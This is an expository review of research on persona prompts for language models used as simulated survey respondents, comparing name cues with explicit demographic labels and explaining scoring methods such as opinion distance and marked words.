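# Name cues versus explicit demographic labels in persona prompts for language models

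## How persona prompts signal identity and how simulated answers are scored

A simulated respondent is a large language model that answers a survey in place of a person. A researcher writes a persona prompt, which leads the model to answer as a particular person or as a member of a group, and follows it with a survey question and its answer options. Repeating this with many personas produces a table of answers that resembles opinion poll results. Some social scientists propose using these tables to test question wording before paying for human respondents. The polling firm Verasight (2025) reports that some start-ups offering AI models as replacements for human respondents were reaching high valuations in mid-2025.

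A researcher who wants a language model to answer as, say, a fifty-year-old Hispanic woman can convey that identity only through the prompt. The prompt can state the identity outright or imply it through a name, a way of speaking, a record of earlier conversation or a life story. If these methods produce different answers, a simulation's findings about what Hispanic women think partly reflect how the prompt was written.

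### One question under five cues

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans, "How much made-up news and information do you think is created by journalists?" The possible answers are "a lot", "some", "not much" and "none". Suppose a researcher wants to know how a Black woman would reply. The invented examples below show five ways of setting up the question.

| Cue | What the model reads before or in place of the original question |
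|---|---|
| Label | You are a Black woman. |
| Name cue | You are Ms. Gadson. |
| Dialect cue | The question, reworded: How much made-up news you think journalists be putting out? |
| Conversation history cue | The record of an earlier chat in which a Black woman asked a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap, with the chatbot's replies. Neither side mentions race or gender. |
| Backstory | I am a Black woman, 52, and I keep the books for a trucking firm in Savannah. I grew up here, the second of four girls, and came back after eight years in the Navy. I read the local paper most mornings and argue about it with my brother-in-law. |

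A label states the demographic attributes. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected the prompts from 47 earlier papers for *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* and found labels written either as ordinary description ("a Hispanic woman") or in a structured style that copies the layout of a survey record ("a person of gender 'female'"). Labels are the most common cue and are still used. For example, the simulation prompts in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) state demographic attributes as plain facts and then ask the survey question, with no life story and no instruction to play a role.

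A name cue leaves the model to infer the group. Lutz and colleagues use forms such as "Ms. Garcia", in which the surname suggests ethnicity and the title suggests gender. A first name can suggest both. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses three published lists of first names and takes from each the fifty most strongly associated with each combination of race (Black or White) and gender. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses North Carolina's voter registration records and accepts a name only if 90 percent of the people with that name have the attribute it is meant to signal.

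A dialect cue is text written in a variety of language associated with a group. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate prompts from Standard American English into African American Vernacular English, turning "I have had" into "I done had", and a native speaker checked the results. They add that many Black Americans do not speak the dialect and that some of its speakers are not Black. For conversation history cues, they used real chats from two collections whose contributors had reported their race and gender. Weeber and colleagues used both real chats and synthetic ones in which a language model played the user.

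A backstory is a first-person account of a life, from a few lines to several paragraphs long. It may contain a label, as the example in the table does, or imply the identity through details. Researchers now also have models write long backstories.

The role format is a separate choice from the name or label. Lutz and colleagues distinguish a direct format ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person format ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview format, in which an interviewer asks about gender and race, an interviewee answers, and the model continues as the interviewee. Each format can use either a name or a label, so two studies that both use names can still differ in how the prompt assigns the persona.

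Tonneau and colleagues, like Weeber and colleagues, use cues to tell a chatbot who is asking it for help, whereas a persona prompt tells the model whom to answer as. A chatbot is unfair if it recommends a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same qualifications, but a simulated respondent is inaccurate if it gives the same answers when simulating a man and a woman on a question where men and women disagree. Studies of how chatbots treat users can show that a model reacts differently to a name and a label, but not which of the two brings its answers closer to real opinion.

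### Where the practice came from

Two papers that first circulated in 2022 set the pattern for persona prompts, one by describing people to a model and the other by giving their names. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the text so far, so changing the opening changes which continuations are likely. Argyle and colleagues reasoned that a biographical opening would move GPT-3 towards the answers of people with that biography. They turned the records of participants in US surveys into profiles of short first-person sentences, one for each attribute, and had GPT-3 continue the text. They called the result a "silicon sample".

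The profiles also dealt with a statistical problem. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model trained on their text has absorbed the wrong mix of people. If *V* is a vote and *B* a background, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

GPT-3 supplies the first factor, how people of a given background vote, and a representative survey supplies the second, how common each background is. The method therefore depends on GPT-3 estimating the first factor accurately. Argyle and colleagues call the property this requires "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in the model's output mirror those in human groups.

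"Out of One, Many" reports three tests. In the first, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged a mixture of unlabeled human and GPT-3 lists. The judges thought that people had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3's, against 33 percent by chance, so GPT-3's lists signaled political identity, but somewhat less clearly than the human lists did.

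The second test compared simulated and reported votes. GPT-3 was given profiles from the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Its average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 in 2012, compared with 0.404 among the human participants. The figures were 0.432 and 0.477 for 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 for 2020. The correlation between each person's simulated and reported votes was 0.90 or more in all three years, on a measure designed for two binary variables. The match was poor for independents who leaned toward neither party.

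In the third test, the model read a person's answers to eleven survey questions in interview form and generated the answer to a twelfth. Argyle and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of survey items was associated, using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average.

These results are strong, but they cover a narrow case. The voting profiles included party identification, which nearly reveals a person's vote in the United States. When Argyle and colleagues removed items one at a time, party was a better predictor than ideology. A prompt that gives only race and gender contains much less information. Other researchers have since reanalysed the work.

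Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, re-ran classic behavioural experiments with simulated participants who had no biographies and differed only in their names. They used US census data to select the 100 most common surnames in each of five racial groups, including only surnames for which at least 90 percent of bearers reported belonging to the group. Adding "Mr." or "Ms." to each gave 1,000 names. The threshold makes the intended group clear, but it excludes surnames that Black and White Americans share, and many surnames on the Black list are West African, Ethiopian or Haitian (Diallo, Tesfaye, Jeanbaptiste).

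Aher and colleagues tested whether names matter using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. They formed 10,000 pairs of names, ran each pair through every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, and recorded the probability that the model would continue with "accept" or "reject". Of the five OpenAI models they tried on this game, only text-davinci-002 responded to the size of the offer as people do.

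With that model, names had a consistent effect. Pairs of names that were unusually likely to reach agreement at one low offer were also likely to do so at another, with correlations above 0.9 across offers of $1 to $4. Titles also had a large effect. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20 percent of the time. The experiment shows that a name can steer a model consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the steering is accurate, because human studies of gender in this game disagree. Aher and colleagues set out to measure differences by gender, not race, and used the surnames mainly to vary the pool of participants. They also noted that surveys may be easier to simulate than behaviour, since online text is full of links between demographics and political opinion.

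*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from fifteen Pew public opinion polls conducted between 2017 and 2021, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Many later studies of persona prompts use it. Nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs first answered the questions without a persona. All 60 groups' answers were closer to those of the general US public than any model's were. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

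Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 of the groups, on 500 questions where the groups often disagree, with three kinds of prompt:

- QA places an earlier multiple-choice question before the survey question, for example one about party membership, with the group's answer already filled in.
- BIO gives the same information as a free-text reply to a biographical question.
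- PORTRAY instructs the model to pretend to be a member of the group.

All three prompts state the identity, so they differ only in how they deliver the label. With them, most models' answers moved modestly closer to the target group's, but the groups that the models had represented worst without a persona still lagged behind. Even this gain is a generous estimate, because for each question Santurkar and colleagues kept whichever prompt came closest to the human answers, which is possible only when those answers are already known. Their score also doesn't show how much a model's answers varied between prompts.

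### From model output to survey answer

A multiple-choice answer can come from the model's probabilities or from its text. In the first method, the prompt labels the options A to D and stops where the answer should begin. The researcher then reads off the probability of each letter as the first token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose the four letters receive 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.90, gives an answer distribution of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Santurkar and colleagues used this method on OpinionQA and handled the option to refuse separately, since refusal has no place on a scale from "a lot" to "none".

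The rescaling is safe when nearly all the probability falls on the listed options. In the Ultimatum Game, text-davinci-002 put 99.5 percent of its probability on the two valid words, and Aher and colleagues advise adjusting the wording until this share is close to 100 percent before looking at any results. On OpinionQA the share was much lower for some models, though Santurkar and colleagues report an average of at least 30 percent. At that level, rescaling treats a minor part of the model's output as a full set of opinions.

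The second method samples several written replies from the model and matches them to the answer options. Weeber and colleagues sampled three replies per prompt and discarded those with no valid answer, which were just under 1 percent. They preferred text to probabilities because chatbot users see only the replies. Argyle and colleagues used probabilities for candidates' names and written replies for the interview-style questions.

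Researchers compare the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of answers from a group of people, and what the model's distribution represents depends on the cue. The label "a Black woman" fits millions of people, so the model's probabilities should be spread out as that population's answers are. A detailed backstory describes one person, who would give one answer, so the spread should come from running many backstories. Name cues fall between the two, and researchers usually average over a list of names.

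### Scoring free text

Some studies ask the simulated respondent to describe itself or explain a view, and these replies need other measures. *Marked Personas* (Cheng et al., 2023) introduced one of the most widely used, which counts words that appear significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group. These are called marked words. The reference groups are White people and men, on the theory that English speakers tend to treat them as the default and mention race or gender only when someone differs from it.

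The calculation divides each word's odds of appearing in the group's texts by its odds in the reference texts, then takes the logarithm. It adjusts this estimate using word frequencies from the rest of the dataset, so that two chance appearances do not make a rare word look important. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z-score, which shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For a combined group such as Black women, a word must pass this test in two separate comparisons, one with texts about White people and one with texts about men.

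A long list of marked words suggests that the model repeats the same themes when describing a group. The list alone does not prove stereotyping, since some words will reflect real differences. The measure also depends on the reference group, and by construction it cannot detect stereotypes about White men.

Text-embedding similarity compares whole replies. A second model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists represents the difference in meaning. Lutz and colleagues calculate the average distance between all replies from one group under one type of prompt and call it semantic diversity. A low value means, for example, that a hundred simulated Hispanic women described themselves in nearly the same way. Researchers can also measure the distance between simulated replies and replies by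 real members of the group. But embeddings capture topic better than stance, so two replies about gun control can be close together while taking opposite sides.

### Opinion distance

For multiple-choice questions, the usual score is opinion distance, which is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human group's. A lower score means the two distributions are closer. The distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement is the share of answers moved times how far they move along the scale of answer options.

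Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey options have an order. If everyone in a group answers "a lot", a model that answers "some" is closer to the group's answer than one that answers "none", but counting only mismatches would treat both as equally wrong. They number the options from 1 to *N*, compute the distance and divide it by *N* − 1, so the result runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (all answers at opposite ends of the scale). They give a final option such as "neither good nor bad" the average position of the others. Their published "alignment" score is 1 minus the average of these distances over all questions.

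With options in order, the calculation needs only running totals. Let H₁ be the share of people who chose the first option, H₂ the share who chose the first or second, and so on, with M₁, M₂ and so on for the model. Then

opinion distance = (|H₁ − M₁| + |H₂ − M₂| + … + |Hₙ₋₁ − Mₙ₋₁|) / (N − 1), where n = N.

If 40 percent of a group answers the question about journalists with "a lot", 30 percent with "some", 20 percent with "not much" and 10 percent with "none", the running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A model that always gives the group's most common answer, "a lot", has running totals of 1, 1 and 1. The gaps between the model's totals and the group's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their sum divided by 3 is 0.33. The table compares this model with three others.

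| Model's behaviour | A lot | Some | Not much | None | Opinion distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Reverses the group's distribution | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.33 |
| Guesses uniformly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Always gives the second most common answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 |

The model that always gives the most common answer scores no better than one that reverses the group's views, and twice as badly as one that spreads its probability evenly across the options. It also scores worse than a model that always gives the second most common answer, "some", because that answer is nearer the middle of the human answers and the probability has a shorter distance to move. So a model can correctly predict what most members of a group would say and still score worse than chance, if chance means an even spread.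 Putting all the probability on one randomly chosen option would give an average score of 0.42 in this example, so readers need to know which baseline a study has used.

Real models behave like the first row of the table. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. When they sharpened the human distributions so that each group's most common answer had nearly all the weight, the model matched liberals and moderates well. With no persona prompt, its alignment score against Democrats' actual answers was 0.718, lower than the 0.804 scored by ada, a far smaller model not trained on human feedback. Lutz and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. It identified groups' majority opinions well, but its average opinion distance was worse than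 that of random answers.

Opinion distance thus depends both on whether the model correctly predicts which way a group leans and on whether its answers are as varied as the group's. If replacing a label with a name only makes an overconfident model's answers more varied, opinion distance can fall even though the model predicts the group's leaning no better. Checking whether the model's most likely answer is also the group's most common one helps distinguish better predictions from more varied answers.

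## Why a name and a label could produce different answers

A researcher can prompt a model to simulate a Black woman by writing "a Black woman" or by using a name such as "Ms. Gadson". The two prompts could produce different answers for four main reasons. Labels and names appear in different kinds of training text, a stated attribute looks relevant to the question, developers train models to be careful with explicit labels, and a name only makes membership in a group more probable. Some of these reasons suggest that a name would bring the answers closer to those of real Black women, while the last suggests that it would mostly make the simulated group's answers harder to tell apart from everyone else's.

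### Text about a group and text by its members

How a model responds to a name or label depends partly on who wrote the text in which that cue usually appears. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that labels and names differ in this respect. Online text rarely states its author's demographic identity. A phrase such as "the Asian person" usually appears in a passage about an Asian person, and an outsider is at least as likely as a member of the group to have written it. Authors' names, however, often appear beside their own words. A label may therefore lead the model to reproduce what outsiders think of a group, while a name may lead it to reproduce what members of the group write.

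If this is right, labels should do more damage for some groups than for others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the outsider's view dominates where outsiders mention an identity more often than members do. For example, White people seldom mention their own race, and outsiders often discuss people who are non-binary or have impaired vision.

The argument has exceptions for both labels and names. People write "as a Black woman, I", which puts a label next to an insider's view, and news reports put names next to a journalist's description. The role format might therefore matter as much as the cue. In an interview transcript, a speaker's name comes before the speaker's words, so a name should help more there than in an instruction to "think of Ms. Gadson". The argument also applies most directly to models trained only to predict online text. Wang and colleagues make no claim about other training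 methods, such as learning from human feedback. They did compare the answers produced with labels and names to those of real group members.

### Stated attributes look relevant

In conversation, people usually mention a fact because it bears on the subject. A prompt that states someone's race and then asks about immigration implies that race should shape the answer, so a model may give different answers for different races whether or not people's actual views differ. A name implies this less strongly, because everyone has a name, whatever the subject.

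Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4 as essentialising identities, which means reducing them to fixed characteristics. When prompted to speak as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration by explaining that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me", though few blind people would mention their eyesight when asked about border policy. It also produced greetings such as "Hey sis" when the label was "Black woman" and "Hey buddy" for a White man.

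The relevance and authorship explanations predict different errors. If labels call up outsiders' views, the model has an inaccurate picture of the group. If labels make an attribute look relevant, the model could have a roughly accurate picture and still exaggerate it. Gaps between groups would then appear even on questions where the groups agree. The exaggeration should be weaker when the label is one fact among many, as in the profiles that Argyle and colleagues built from survey records.

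### Caution learned after pretraining

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful and to avoid prejudiced output. This post-training could make the model respond to a label by cautiously giving every group the same bland answer, or by overcorrecting away from the stereotype, and neither response describes the group. If names don't trigger these reactions, the answers they produce would reflect more of what the model absorbed from its training text, including the stereotypes. So this argument, unlike the previous two, gives no reason to expect names to produce a more accurate portrait.

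Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, showed that a model can look fair on direct questions and still associate groups with stereotypes. They tested eight post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On an existing benchmark, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98 percent of the questions that lacked the information needed to answer. Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. Their version gives the model a list of words and has it write one of two terms, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

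bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men) − 1.

A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means the pairings don't lean either way. The models showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

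In a second test, the models wrote profiles of two people and decided which role each should get. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs. It was less biased when it answered yes or no about one person at a time.

Bai and colleagues compared direct with indirect questions, and their indirect tests used both labels and names, so these results don't establish that labels trigger a caution that names avoid. Within a single task, the word association test, the label "black" drew the strongest racial bias, African and Arabic names drew less, and Asian and Hispanic names drew none.

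Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for the cause by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly, the model agreed with negative associations for "black" 49.6 percent of the time before post-training and 8.1 percent after. In an indirect word-association task, however, the share of replies that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where 50 percent would be unbiased. When the same indirect task used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's share was 38.5 percent.

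Activations in a smaller Llama 3 model suggest an explanation. After post-training, the model represented an ambiguous "black" or "white" mainly as a colour, but represented the names in terms of race. Sun and colleagues hypothesise that safety training takes effect only when the model represents race. If so, a name that clearly signals race can trigger the same caution as a label. When a name doesn't trigger that caution, the model may not have inferred the group, in which case the name would be a poor persona prompt.

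In one example from *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer a question that invited a stereotype when the prompt contained either the label "Muslim" or the name "Mohammed", but gave the stereotyped answer when the prompt described a person who prays five times a day. *ImplicitBBQ* also reports signs of overcorrection. On a bias scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores mean answers that go against the stereotype, Mistral-7B scored −0.64 and Llama-3.3-70B −0.50 on questions that stated where people came from, even though the passage contained the correct answer. When customs implied the region instead, scores stayed between 0.01 and 0.07. This supports the idea that labels cause overcorrection, but the comparison was with customs, not names.

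### Gender labels and names in ADHD self-diagnosis

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, compared labels and names directly. They gave GPT-4o first-person descriptions of ADHD symptoms, based on Reddit posts, and had it match each description with one of three options. In the label condition, the options were "women", "men" and "basketball", which was included to check for meaningless answers. In the name condition, a woman's name replaced "women" and a man's name replaced "men". Five names for each gender gave 25 pairs, such as Kristin and Shawn.

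For symptoms of inattention, GPT-4o chose "women" in 80.4 percent of its valid answers but a woman's name in only 38.5 percent. For descriptions that combined inattention with hyperactivity, the figures were 93.1 and 60.7 percent. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan compared these results with a sample of 2,110 adult patients at Dutch clinics, where women made up 59.2 percent of patients with the inattentive type and 61.3 percent of those with the combined type. The results for names matched the clinical figure almost exactly for the combined type but were below it for the inattentive type, while the results for labels were above it for both. The clinical sample is a debatable reference because most studies find that more males than females receive the diagnosis.

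Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the labels may have activated training against bias, which then overcorrected towards women. The result for inattention cannot be explained by the name being a weak signal of gender. If "Kristin" only weakly indicated a woman to GPT-4o, the model's choices would have moved from 80 percent towards 50, but they fell past 50 to 38.5.

But the order of the options might explain the difference. The label prompts always listed "women" before "men", while the name prompts always listed the man's name first. A tendency to pick the first option would raise the women's share under labels and lower it under names, which is the observed pattern. The experiment cannot separate this tendency from overcorrection. It also tested only GPT-4o, which was choosing whom a symptom belonged to, not answering as that person.

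### A name as a weak signal

The fourth argument needs no difference in how a model treats labels and names. "A Black woman" leaves no doubt about the group, but a name only makes the group more probable. If a name affects the answer only through the group that the model infers, then

p(answer | cue) = Σ p(group | cue) × p(answer | group), summed over all groups.

In a hypothetical example with two groups, Black and White, the model answers "a lot" to the question about journalists 60 percent of the time under the label "Black" and 30 percent under the label "White", a gap of 30 points. Two names then replace the labels. The model gives "Black" a probability of 0.35 for the first name and 0.05 for the second.

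- First name: 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 30 = 40.5 percent
- Second name: 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 30 = 31.5 percent

With two groups, the gap between the names is the label gap multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities, or 30 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 9 points. The model's associations with Black and White people are the same throughout, yet the gap between the names is less than a third of the gap between the labels.

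People also find names ambiguous. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, collected 44,170 judgments of 600 full names from 4,026 US residents. Although the names came from lists of those most distinctive of each group, respondents identified the intended race only 85 percent of the time for their own group's names and 71 percent for other groups'. Surnames are especially weak signals that someone is Black. Crabtree and colleagues required at least 90 percent of a surname's bearers to be White for their White list, but had to lower the threshold to 45 percent for their Black list. Gender is usually easier to signal, since a title such as "Ms." indicates it directly. The formula therefore predicts that replacing labels with names such as "Ms. Gadson" will shrink racial differences much more than gender differences.

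The calculation rests on three assumptions. First, the name must affect the answer only through the group the model infers from it, which experimenters call the excludability assumption. Second, a group must have the same effect on the answer whether the model infers it or the prompt states it. The arguments from authorship, relevance and post-training are all reasons to doubt this. Third, the model must weight its answers by the probability it assigns to each group. A model that always assumed the more probable group would treat both names in the example as White and produce no gap.

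### A better portrait or a fainter one

If a model uses fewer stereotypes with names than with labels, it may be representing the group more accurately, or the names may be identifying the group less clearly. Counts of marked words are especially poor at distinguishing these explanations, because shrinking every difference between groups can remove many words from the list even when the model's associations stay the same.

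A smaller opinion distance doesn't show whether labels exaggerate group differences either. Labels could produce a 30-point gap between Black and White simulated respondents on each of two questions. If the real gap is 10 points on the first question and 30 on the second, the labels exaggerate the first gap but match the second.

| | Real gap | Gap under labels | Names, if only fainter | Names, if a better portrait |
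|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exaggerate | 10 | 30 | 9 | about 10 |
| Labels are accurate | 30 | 30 | 9 | about 30 |

If a name signals a demographic group more weakly than an explicit label does, it will shrink both the real and the exaggerated differences between groups in the model's answers. A study that asked only questions on which labels exaggerate these differences could therefore conclude that names are more accurate, and miss that they also understate real disagreements. A convincing test needs answers from real members of each group and must include questions on which the groups strongly disagree. Names represent the groups better if they reduce the false differences while preserving the real ones.

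Researchers can also vary how strongly a name signals a group. If names only weaken the label's exaggerations, then names from which the model infers the group more confidently should bring those exaggerations back. If names instead lead the model to depict the group more accurately, the differences between groups should stay close to the real ones even with stronger names.

### What else a name carries

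Names are also imperfect cues for race and ethnicity, and the best-documented problem is that they signal social class too. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, gathered 151,899 judgments of 1,000 names from 11,530 people in five surveys. Respondents thought that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names, and they ranked Hispanic names lower still. Even when one survey stated the person's education, respondents placed Black names in a lower class than White names with the same degree. The difference was smaller, but still present, when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

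If language models have learned the same associations, the excludability assumption fails. Answers given under the name "Lakisha" would then reflect the model's associations with both Black women and low incomes, and the gap between the answers for two names could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts. Choosing more distinctive names may not help, because the names Americans most readily recognise as Black are those common among less educated parents.

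A study of discrimination might want to keep the class associations that names carry, since Crabtree and colleagues point out that these may be part of how racial discrimination works. They are harder to defend in a simulated survey, which usually aims to represent a group at all its income levels. Labels don't necessarily avoid the problem, because a model can also infer class from "a Black woman". In their 2023 study of validated names, Crabtree and colleagues warn that direct statements of race may carry even more unintended information than names do.

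Many identities have no names to signal them. Vedula and colleagues list age and socio-economic status, and Wang and colleagues add non-binary identity and impaired vision. A name's meaning also changes with place, as with Jean, which is a woman's name in English and a man's in French. Vedula and colleagues tried using characteristics instead of names, such as "has wrinkles" for old age. They dropped race from their benchmark because no characteristic they tried for it produced enough agreement among human judges.

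In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that researchers cannot know how well names indicate identity without asking the people who have them. They cite an evaluation of software that infers gender and race from names, in which error rates ranged from 4.6 to 86 percent across tools. The software misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean. Leaving out ambiguous names, as Aher and colleagues did with surnames that Black and White Americans share, produces selection bias instead.

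The ethical objection follows from these errors. Assigning gender by name misgenders many transgender people and leaves out non-binary people, and it reinforces the assumption that names reveal identity. Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study what models associate with names, but only "marginally acceptable" to draw broader conclusions from imaginary people with assigned identities. They reject findings about real people that rest solely on names. Simulated respondents are imaginary, but researchers use them to estimate what real people think. A simulation that relies on names without checking the results against human answers therefore comes close to what Gautam and colleagues reject.

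Researchers who run audit studies have faced many of these problems for decades. In an audit study, employers or landlords receive applications that differ mainly in the applicant's name, and the researcher compares the responses. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names to signal race in experiments*, Butler and Homola (2017) used an audit with many names to test the excludability assumption and concluded that this use of names is justified. Despite their findings on class, Crabtree and colleagues don't recommend giving up names. They advise researchers to pretest names and choose ones that suit the quantity they want to estimate.

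The same practice can improve persona prompts. The 600 validated names come with ratings of perceived race, income, education and citizenship, so a researcher can pick Black and White names that people associate with similar incomes. Using several names per group also prevents one unusual name from determining the result, although it cannot remove an association that all the names share. But the ratings describe what Americans infer from a name, and a language model's associations may differ. Researchers therefore need to repeat the pretest on the model they plan to use.

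## Named and labelled personas compared with real group members

Wang and colleagues tested their argument about authorship by comparing models' answers with those of 3,200 people. Names often brought simulated Black respondents closer to real ones than labels did. In *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs*, Giorgi, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave names to hundreds of simulated workers and found no significant difference between those with Black names and those with White names, although labels had produced a very large one. The two studies measured different things, so a name that the model treats as a weak signal could look like an improvement in the first and a failure in the second.

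### Members' answers and outsiders' imitations

Wang and colleagues studied 16 identities: three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations and three categories of disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 people outside the group imitated a member. The outsiders who imitated Black women, for example, were about half men and mostly White. If labels lead a model to repeat what outsiders think of a group, its answers should resemble the imitations more than the members' own answers.

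Participants described what it is like to have the identity "in American society today" and gave their views on two political topics. From a large 2022 election survey, Wang and colleagues chose the two topics on which people's answers were most closely related to identity. For combinations of race and gender, these were healthcare and gun regulation. Some participants also did annotation tasks, such as judging whether social media posts were toxic. Everyone answered in their own words and then placed the answer on a five-point scale.

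GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, all current in mid-2023, answered the same questions 100 times per identity. Wizard Vicuna was trained on examples without refusals or moralising, so its answers show whether a problem persists without that part of post-training. GPT-3.5 rated all the models' answers on the five-point scale, whereas the human participants had rated their own.

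Before comparing texts, Wang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "Black person", so that an answer could not match a group just by naming it. They then used six measures of similarity:

- Two counted shared words and word pairs, using either the average distance to all the human answers or the distance to the nearest one.
- Two did the same with text embeddings.
- Two compared the five-point ratings, using the Wasserstein distance and the difference in means.

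For each measure, they tested whether the model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations.

When prompted with labels, the models often gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to its members' own answers, though the evidence was weakest for the annotation tasks. On the question about life in America, outsiders overstated how hard it is to belong to a racial group, and the models overstated it even more. GPT-4 exaggerated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and women. A model that had only absorbed the outsiders' view would exaggerate as much as they did, so who wrote the training text cannot be the whole explanation.

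The comparison is also limited because members and outsiders often gave answers that did not differ significantly, and where they agree, it matters little which of them a model resembles. The differences were clearer for Black people, especially Black women. A few participants may also have used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and suspected this in zero to eight answers per set.

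### Eight names in place of four labels

The names experiment covered only the four combinations of race and gender, with two full names for each.

| Group | Names |
|---|---|
| Black women | Ebony Washington, Imani Pierre |
| Black men | Darnell Pierre, DeShawn Washington |
| White women | Emily Miller, Molly Cook |
| White men | Connor Miller, Jake Cook |

For Black men and Black women, using names instead of labels usually made the models' answers more like group members' own answers, relative to the imitations. Exceptions included Black men on Llama-2. Names helped White personas less.

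The result for White personas fits the authorship argument poorly, because that argument implies that replacing the label "White" should help. The replacement may have helped less because White members and their imitators gave similar answers, which would leave little room for improvement.

Besides the cue, the two prompts differed in role format, and only the label prompt mentioned the country. The label prompt was "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America", while the name prompt was "You are Ebony Washington. Speak exactly like you are Ebony Washington." Wang and colleagues tested four wordings of the prompt with the label "Black woman", including "Speak exactly like you are", by asking where the persona liked to go on vacation. The answers overlapped heavily for every model except GPT-3.5. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the other models' results, although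 the check covered only one group and one harmless question.

The named personas may also have been given a label, because one of the questions was "What is it like to be a Black woman in American society today?" Unless Wang and colleagues reworded it for those personas, only the questions on healthcare and guns allow a clean comparison between a name and a label.

The similarity scoring matters more for interpreting the result, because each test compares a persona's distance from the members' answers with its distance from the imitations. A named persona can therefore score better by being further from the imitations, even if it is no closer to the members. If a name led the model to write a generic answer that hardly mentioned race, the answer would lack the exaggerations that imitators add and so look more authentic.

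### Less variety than among people

With both names and labels, the models' answers were also less varied than those of real group members for nearly every identity, model and measure of variety. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely text.

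The models' accounts of being non-binary often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if every non-binary person used "they". One real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who qualifies as non-binary.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as people's overall. Wang and colleagues raised it from the default of 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4, where the model began to write nonsense. Its answers contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's only at 1.4, and that was because they were incoherent. They still fell short on the other three measures of variety. Wizard Vicuna showed the same pattern, becoming incoherent at 1.8.

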